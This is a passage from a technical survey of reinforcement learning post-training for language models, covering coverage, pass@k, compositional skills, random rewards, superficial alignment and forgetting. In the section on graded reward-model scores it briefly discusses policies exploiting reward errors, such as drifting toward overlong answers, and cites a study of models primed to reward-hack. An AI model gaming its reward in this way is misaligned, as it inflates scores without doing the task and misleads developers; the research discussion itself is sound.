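The unaltered model benefited most from partial credit. It learned to combine steps it could already carry out, and some of its solutions differed from the planted one. The model with the planted solution already succeeded often enough to learn from the all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit barely helped it.

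For the film quote, the researchers based partial credit on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's final success rate from 10 to 49 percent and Qwen2-1.5B's from 0.7 to 7 percent. But the planted version of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quote less often than it did with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near copy already earned almost full credit.

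In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the two clearest successes started with the target behavior at 0.5 and 3.9 percent, which is rare but common enough to turn up in ordinary sampling. None of the models that started at 0 percent learned the target with either kind of reward. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors that have almost no probability in the base model.

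Partial credit can raise a model's reward without leading it to the correct answer, as happened with the suppressed AIME model. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could get without the right answer, so nearly all its responses must have received all the available partial credit, perhaps by answering 118. None of the 128 test samples was correct. The model had relearned the steps but not the final answer that the earlier training had suppressed.

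The outcome also depends on more than the starting probability. With an all-or-nothing reward, the film quote went from 3.5 to 99.9 percent in one 7-billion-parameter model, while the AIME solution went from 3.9 to only 10.2 percent in another. One reason may be that the quote is a single fixed string, whereas a correct derivation can take many forms, so reinforcing one form does less to raise the probability of the others.

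### Coverage and pretraining loss

Coverage is the probability that a model gives to good responses before reinforcement learning begins. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this idea into a quantity that depends on how many samples a developer can afford. Let $\pi$ be a distribution of good responses, $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model and $N$ the number of samples. The coverage profile is

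$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of good responses that the model produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so a lower value means better coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling succeeds if and only if this value is low.

Minimizing pretraining loss is equivalent to minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over the training distribution, and an average can hide a group of prompts on which the model almost never succeeds. Suppose that only responses from $\pi$ are correct, and compare two hypothetical models. Model A assigns correct responses a total probability of 1 in 20 on every prompt. Model B answers 80 percent of prompts perfectly but assigns correct responses a total probability of only 1 in 22,000 on the rest.

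| Model | Average log ratio (nats) | $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | Success with 1 sample | Success with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0% | 5% | 99% |
| B | 2.0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much better on the first attempt. But during reinforcement learning, Model A could find a correct answer to nearly every prompt, while Model B would almost never receive a reward on a fifth of them.

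Response length makes the loss still harder to interpret. A small error on every token adds up over a long response, even if the model can produce good responses often enough. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths in graphs, the KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. KL also kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes worsened. At large $N$, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL did.

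A model can have good coverage even when its loss is very high. If one good response in 1,000 never appears in the training data, a model that fits the data exactly gives it zero probability. The expected loss is then infinite, but the model still covers 99.9 percent of good responses. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that next-token prediction can reach good coverage with less data than it needs for a low sequence-level loss.

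Their proof concerns best-of-N sampling, and they say that the role of coverage in reinforcement learning is less well understood. In most cases, researchers can't compute the coverage profile directly because the distribution $\pi$ is unknown, so they usually estimate coverage by sampling many responses and checking whether any is correct.

Pretraining loss can still predict success after reinforcement learning very well when the models are similar. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of many sizes on the same kind of data. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and single-attempt success after reinforcement learning was between −0.93 and −0.99. Coverage therefore seems to have an advantage when success depends on rare responses.

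### The case that training only amplifies

If an all-or-nothing reward can only reinforce solutions the model already finds, reinforcement learning might never teach it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct.

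The trained models were better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

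Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 if it improves performance on some problems at the expense of others. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5 percent of the time. If training raises one rate to 60 percent and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5 to 30 percent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23.

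A model can get a math problem right by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On AIME 2024, the starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4. Results on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, followed the same general pattern, although in one group of problems the trained model solved one that the starting model had not.

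Several possible fixes didn't change the result. Six training algorithms gave similar scores. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to restore its randomness, left it below the starting model at large $k$. A small KL penalty hardly changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, because these solutions could contain methods the smaller model had never used. Yue and colleagues present their finding as a limit of current methods and leave open whether much more training would change it.

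In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) traced amplification to known pretraining data. They trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text and worked solutions. The solutions came from three datasets with recognizable formats. Two used different styles of code, and the third used ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

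The models quickly settled on one format, usually the one in which they were most accurate, even when another format was more common at the start. One 150-million-parameter model initially used the first code format, TinyGSM, for 28 percent of its answers and the second, OpenMathInstruct1, for 62 percent. Within one pass through the training problems, it had switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. A 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, although that was initially its least common format.

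One run didn't follow the covariance rule from the discussion of sycophancy, which predicts a shift toward the more accurate format. After the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model started with a similar mix of formats and was still more accurate with TinyGSM, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with a lower score. The outcome must also depend on something besides starting frequencies and accuracies, such as how quickly the model improves within each format. Zhao and colleagues did find improvement within a format, since a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still gained from reinforcement learning.

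### New combinations of old skills

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then rewarded it for applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen and longer chains than those in training. The skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results.

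The model learned to combine functions only when the reward required it. In an online account of their work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues hold only for tasks on which the starting model already does well. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved 96 percent of one benchmark when given 256 attempts at each problem, which left little room to show new abilities there.

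*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this view with an artificial language in which the researchers could check every step against the rules. The pretraining data contained only chains of basic rewriting rules. After training with a reward for only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples.

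Two other studies had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69 percent, but models usually still failed on problems that combined two skills. Training included no such problems, so this result agrees with the finding that training on single functions isn't enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) is a more direct challenge because its reward did require combination. The model had learned each kind of step, but reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts produced no improvement. The same training worked well when the earlier supervised data included two-part examples.

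### When each side is right

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by distinguishing whether the starting model can perform each step of a solution from whether complete solutions ever appear among its samples. If both are true, training can make those solutions more frequent. If the model can perform every step but never combines them, an all-or-nothing reward may have nothing to reinforce. If it lacks a necessary step, developers may need to teach that step first.

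Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for fully correct solutions. The table gives single-attempt success before and after reinforcement learning:

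| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

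All three models in the third row performed each of F and G almost perfectly on its own, but only Gemma learned to combine them. The difference was that Gemma already had a few rare successes before reinforcement learning, which were enough for training to begin. In its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 problems only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. The held-out test used 9,600 samples, too few to reliably detect successes this rare, since a model with that success rate would score zero about 64 percent of the time.

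This makes the disagreement between *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues easier to understand. Two models can have the same basic skills but differ in whether they ever produce a complete solution by chance. But Qu didn't test those models, and the experiment doesn't show that measuring the skills separately improves predictions when the success rate of complete solutions is already known. In the second row, models learned to use G within complete solutions while still failing almost every test of G alone.

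The table also shows that pass@k can rise when it starts well below 100 percent. In the last row, pass@64 increased from 53 to 97 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but for Gemma it was already 99 percent and could hardly increase. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models closer to Gemma, with high success rates at large $k$.

The July 2026 chess study by Shen and colleagues shows both kinds of change in a single model. Chess has a limited number of legal moves, so the researchers could estimate the probability of every move before and after training. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written as move sequences, and then rewarded them for solving complete puzzles.

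On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favored. On harder ones, it more often brought a correct move from below 5 percent into the model's top three choices, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. These two effects partly offset each other when the model had many attempts (large $k$). Success in one attempt rose throughout, while success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model. A uniform sharpening of the starting probabilities fit the changes only moderately well.

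A move with a probability of 4 percent isn't new in Yue and colleagues' sense, because a few dozen samples would usually include it. But a complete solution can be much rarer than its parts. If a puzzle needs three correct moves, each with a probability of 4 percent, the model finds all three only about once in 15,600 attempts. If training on other puzzles raises each probability to 80 percent, the model finds the complete solution in about half of its attempts. People can reasonably call this either amplification of the steps or discovery of the solution.

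A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding it on easier problems can prepare it for harder ones, and developers can design training data to take advantage of this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

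### Rewards that carry no information

Random rewards are the extreme case, because they favor no response over any other. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

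The same method improved models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families little or not at all, and made some of them worse. The researchers therefore looked for a behavior specific to the Qwen models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they included code and 28.0 percent of the time when they didn't. After training with random or other uninformative rewards, the model used code in roughly 90 percent or more of its answers. Prompting the model to use code also raised its accuracy.

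The switch to code explains only part of the gain. The starting accuracy was $0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$ percent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy to 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points instead of 21.4. The model must also have become more accurate on at least one kind of answer, or changed in some other way that raised its score.

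Random rewards should strengthen a behavior as often as they weaken it, so a consistent increase needs another cause. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO and which limits changes to a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 percent in either direction, a token at 90 percent can never reach the upper limit of 108 percent, so clipping restricts only decreases, which stop at 72 percent. A token at 1 percent is restricted in both directions, at 1.2 and 0.8 percent. Increases and decreases that would otherwise cancel out therefore favor tokens that were already likely.

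*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this bias can serve as the learning signal. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, the objection is that the bias is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards. On this account, the strength of the starting model matters more than clipping.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and inverted rewards to check this. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage in Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME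 2025, which is newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and identifies layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes much of the explanation it is testing.

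Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give it a high score before training. These explanations can all be partly true, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

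### Random rewards on OLMo 3

Clay and colleagues found that the same procedure can seriously damage a model. They trained the supervised version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards between 0 and 1. After about 400 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 86 to about 32 percent. The damage was mostly confined to mathematics, the subject of the training prompts. The model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from about 65 to 62 percent, and its score for following formatting instructions fell from about 79 to 77 percent.

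With 10,000 prompts from mathematics, programming and instruction following, the model's outputs became much more random and all three scores collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 mathematics prompts, but training on 10,000 general chat prompts barely raised its score on one mathematics test and lowered its score on another. Each prompt was also repeated less often in the larger sets, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of prompt variety and repetition.

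Clay and colleagues explain the results on the small set as a sharpening of whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if its usual reasoning is correct and hurts if it isn't. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. OLMo 3 already answered 86 percent of GSM8K problems correctly, so sharpening should have preserved its accuracy. Its outputs did become slightly less random, but its accuracy fell, so noise must also have moved it toward worse answers.

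### Graded scores from a reward model

Graded scores let RLHF avoid the complete lack of signal that stopped the all-or-nothing runs. A policy that never produces an ideal answer can still learn from the difference between a poor answer and a slightly better one. Low coverage should therefore be less of an obstacle in RLHF, as long as the scores rise along a path the policy can follow.

The AIME experiment made this condition unusually easy to meet, because the judge had a list of the steps in one known problem, with weights chosen to lead to the answer. A reward model, by contrast, has to learn what counts as progress from comparisons between ordinary responses. It may score a useful intermediate step too low, or score a mediocre answer so highly that the policy stops improving there, as in the partial-credit experiments described earlier.

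Graded scores can also lead a policy to bad responses that it would almost never find by chance. Suppose a policy's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model prefers longer answers. A 500-word answer is six standard deviations above the average, so at first it appears about once in a billion samples. If each round of training raises the average by 25 words, such answers become typical after 12 rounds. If the reward model instead overrated only 500-word answers, the policy would probably never produce one and be rewarded for it. A low starting probability therefore protects against isolated errors in the reward much better than against errors that grow gradually.

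The starting policy still affects which errors the policy learns to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a policy can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the response that triggers it. In one study it cites, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after the researchers had primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Removing a behavior before training might offer similar protection. In the AIME example, the policy did not produce the suppressed answer while it earned nearly full partial credit for the steps leading to it, but this evidence covers only one answer to one problem.

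The random-reward results matter for RLHF when a reward model can't distinguish between a policy's responses, because its scores may then differ only by noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so on such prompts it would train on something close to random rewards. An algorithm without this division would barely change the policy.

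## Which tokens and abilities change, and which stay

A tuned chat model and the pretrained model it came from usually agree on the next token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how often in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had the tuned model answer a query, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the query and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's token ranked in its predictions. These are the averages over 1,000 queries for Llama-2-7b and its chat version:

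| Type of position | Rank of the token in the pretrained model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

The shifted tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, these included "Chihuahua" and most details of its size. Shifts were most common near the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice had an average rank below 5 among the pretrained model's predictions, and the two models' predictions kept getting closer after that.

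These figures overstate how similar the models' answers would be if each wrote its own. When the pretrained model ranks a late token, its input already contains the tuned model's text up to that point, including the decision to answer or refuse. If agreement were independent across positions, a pretrained model writing alone would match the first ten tokens only about 8 percent of the time ($0.777^{10}$). Ranks also don't show changes in probability. A token that rises from 40 to 95 percent counts as unshifted if it was already first, even though the model's answers become much less varied.

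The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training either. Llama-2-chat had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning. All three models had similarly low shares of shifted positions, and many of the same words shifted, so supervised fine-tuning can produce this pattern without reward training.

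### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The token counts seem to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues stated in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000. Lin and colleagues gave pretrained models a system prompt and three worked examples, without changing the weights. On their own evaluation, the prompted models matched or beat some tuned models, including Llama-2-70b-chat.

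*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that simple methods can achieve some alignment, not how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive post-training, which is hard to explain if the model only has to learn a format.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute with a measurable definition. They define the complexity of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ when it can use a model's weights $\theta$:

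$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a set of weight changes. Nobody can compute its exact minimum length, but each program found gives an upper limit. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance out of a pretrained model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while a post-trained model reached the same level with a program several orders of magnitude shorter.

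This supports the claim that adapting a pretrained model can take little information. It fits the claim about formats less well, because a choice of format shouldn't take gigabytes to describe. The measure also counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a small change to a model could still require a long search.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open models and their post-trained versions. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from a model's internal activations, then compared the probes' results with the model's answers. For statements with and without negation, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. On average, post-training made the models' answers about whether a person or an AI had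 written a German text worse, though the probes still separated the texts well.

In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, authorship judgments changed during supervised fine-tuning, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. Post-training thus mostly changed how the models used what they already represented, as the hypothesis predicts, but the change extended beyond the last layers and affected whether answers were right.

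*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for a stronger version of the hypothesis, that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. As in the similar dispute over whether reinforcement learning only amplifies existing solutions, the answer depends on whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new capability.

### A few decisive tokens

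Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes even fewer tokens than chat tuning, but those changes can determine whether an answer is correct. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) reversed the earlier comparison by having the starting model write solutions to MATH-500 problems and checking which token the trained model would have chosen at each position.

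In four pairs of Qwen models, the trained model preferred a token that the starting model had ranked second to fifth at only 1.0 to 4.0 percent of positions. It preferred a token from outside the starting model's top five at 0.01 to 0.12 percent. The starting model was more uncertain where the preferred token changed, with entropy about 8 to 13 times as high as at unchanged positions. These shares aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2-chat, because a different model wrote the text and the training covered only mathematics.

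To test whether these tokens caused the gain in accuracy, Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's token wherever it differed from the starting model's. Accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly, but this is nearly guaranteed because replacing every differing token reproduces the trained model's solution. In a more informative test, they inserted the trained model's token only where the starting model's entropy was high, which affected 1.2 to 8.3 percent of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's in one 7-billion-parameter pair, came close in another, and was substantially higher than the starting model's in the other two.

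ReasonMaxxer is a training method that samples solutions from the starting model once and trains only at positions where the model is uncertain, favoring tokens from correct solutions over tokens from incorrect ones. It matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks at about a thousandth of the training cost. It still requires checking which solutions are correct, so it removes the repeated sampling but not the reward.

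A change to a small share of tokens can still be substantial. At 2 percent, a 1,000-token solution contains about 20 changed choices, and one of them may come at the step where the original solution went wrong.

### Easier access to stored facts

Factual recall gives clearer evidence of a gain that style can't explain. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions directly, without written reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A language model graded the answers so that a correct answer in different words would still count, but it graded them for correctness rather than preference. The researchers removed test questions about facts in the training set.

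These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

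On PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects, reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage over supervised fine-tuning, at only 0.2 to 1.9 points. The same judge gave the rewards and graded the tests, which could have inflated the scores, but in a check of 200 answers the judge never accepted one that people had rejected.

Before training, the models already stored many of the facts they learned to give. With 256 attempts per question, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. If the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, the trained model gave it as its first choice about half the time. When it had appeared in none, the trained model still gave it 6 to 13 percent of the time.

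Sharpening the starting distribution can't account for all of this. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped the original models, so on many questions a wrong answer must have been more common than the correct one. Reinforcement learning made correct answers more common than those wrong ones, on questions where it had never rewarded an answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result, in which training on rare facts helped the model retrieve common facts that it couldn't retrieve before.

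The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 initial samples. They made up about 18 percent of the data, but training on them alone produced 83 percent of the full gain, compared with 31 percent for questions the model usually answered correctly. For some of the failed questions, correct answers were too rare to show up in 128 samples, and training reinforced them when they appeared later. But starting accuracy can be too low for training to work well. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4 to 5 percent, none of the training methods helped much.

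### How one update affects other responses

Training can improve recall of facts it never rewarded because the same weights produce every answer. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyzes how an update spreads. At each position, a language model turns the text so far, $c$, into a feature vector $\phi(c)$, and its last layer turns that vector into a logit for every token. Suppose training gives reward $r$ to a token $v$ that the model sampled after text $c$. The change to the last layer then alters the logits after some other text $c'$ by

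$$\Delta z(c') = \eta\, r\, \big(\phi(c') \cdot \phi(c)\big)\, \big(e_v - \pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $e_v$ is a vector with 1 for token $v$ and 0 for every other token. If the feature vectors of two contexts have a positive dot product, rewarding $v$ in one context raises its logit more than any other token's in both. The dot products are usually positive. In Pythia-2.8B, feature vectors from different examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.25. If two vectors have equal length and a similarity of 0.6, an update that raises a token's logit by 0.10 in one context raises it by 0.06 in the other.

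Tomihari argues that the spread of updates through shared features makes models more confident, because the tokens sampled and reinforced usually have high probability already. But this argument applies to one sample at a time. If every token receives the same reward, the changes cancel on average, because the mean of $e_v$ over the policy's samples is exactly $\pi$. Shared features therefore explain the spread of updates better than the overall rise in confidence, which also depends on differences in reward and on chance in sampling.

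When Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with scores from ArmoRM, a learned reward model, the model became more confident. The entropy of the first token fell steadily, and the responses became less varied in meaning and style. When both the supervised model and the trained model used best-of-N sampling, the gap between them narrowed as N increased, so part of the gain came from more often producing good responses that the supervised model produced only sometimes.

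### Why training on a model's own samples forgets less

Updates that spread can also damage abilities unrelated to the training task. Researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting, and InstructGPT's alignment tax was a milder case. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning used a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, it preserved the old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

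Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and training on the model's own samples leads to one near the starting point. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent, and wrong answers the other half. Each of these policies is always correct:

| Policy | A | B | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A and B in proportion | 80% | 20% | 0.69 |
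| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Always gives B | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use B leads to the policy in the third row. Reinforcement learning samples A four times as often as B and rewards both, so it ends up near one of the policies in the first two rows. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the policy in the first row. In practice it may drift toward the second, but that policy is still much closer to the starting model than the third. The advantage of a nearby solution shrinks when the model rarely succeeds. If it initially succeeds only 1 percent of the time, even the closest policy that is always correct is 4.6 nats away.

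To connect distance with forgetting, the researchers measured how far the tuned model $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

This is forward KL, whereas the table and the proof use reverse KL. Developers can calculate forward KL without any data from the old tasks. In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on forward KL explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Reverse KL explained 93 percent, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent.

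Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on the training target than on the algorithm. In the image network, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On science questions, the researchers removed negative examples from reinforcement learning and added them to offline training. With or without negative examples, only the methods that used the model's own current samples preserved the old abilities well.

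Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with other models and tasks, again with verifiable rewards. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

| Task in training | Gain, supervised | Loss on other tasks, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss on other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
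| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most settings. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group also forgot little, though it learned less. The low forgetting therefore most likely comes from the use of fresh samples.

One result is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers written by the starting model. Those answers follow the distribution in the first row of the earlier table, the closest possible target, yet the models still forgot a lot, so a nearby target is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. They also report that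 the link between KL and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

### Learning rates and other challenges

The settings for supervised fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that developers usually choose the learning rate and batch size that score best on the new task, and these can be much harsher than necessary. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, lowering both reduced its score on the new task by 1 point but kept its score on the old tasks 9 points higher. In the MMLU case from the table above, different settings let supervised fine-tuning match GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

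Joshi and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, which trains a model on its own samples but uses demonstrations instead of rewards. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, the two methods had similar results on science and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Training on a model's own samples thus seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't always necessary. The size of the remaining advantage is uncertain, because only one of these comparisons involved reinforcement learning and *RL's Razor* found a clear difference even after varying the settings.

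How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model after both learned from a larger Qwen model's solutions, presumably because those solutions were less like Gemma's own. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one test outside the training domain.

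Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual training prompts and found that, in mathematics, a model kept improving on some while getting worse on others, which limited its overall progress. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a KL penalty measured on the current task protects earlier tasks only if their data are similar to the current task's. This would explain why a stronger penalty didn't remove InstructGPT's alignment tax.

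There is less evidence for learned reward models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that their helpfulness and safety rewards fell as they moved further from their starting point, though larger models lost less. This supports a link between distance and forgetting, but the paper doesn't compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. A learned reward may weaken the protection against forgetting that a model gets from training on its own samples. Under GRPO, a correct-or-incorrect reward stops driving updates once every answer is correct, whereas a reward model's graded scores can keep moving the policy away from its starting point.
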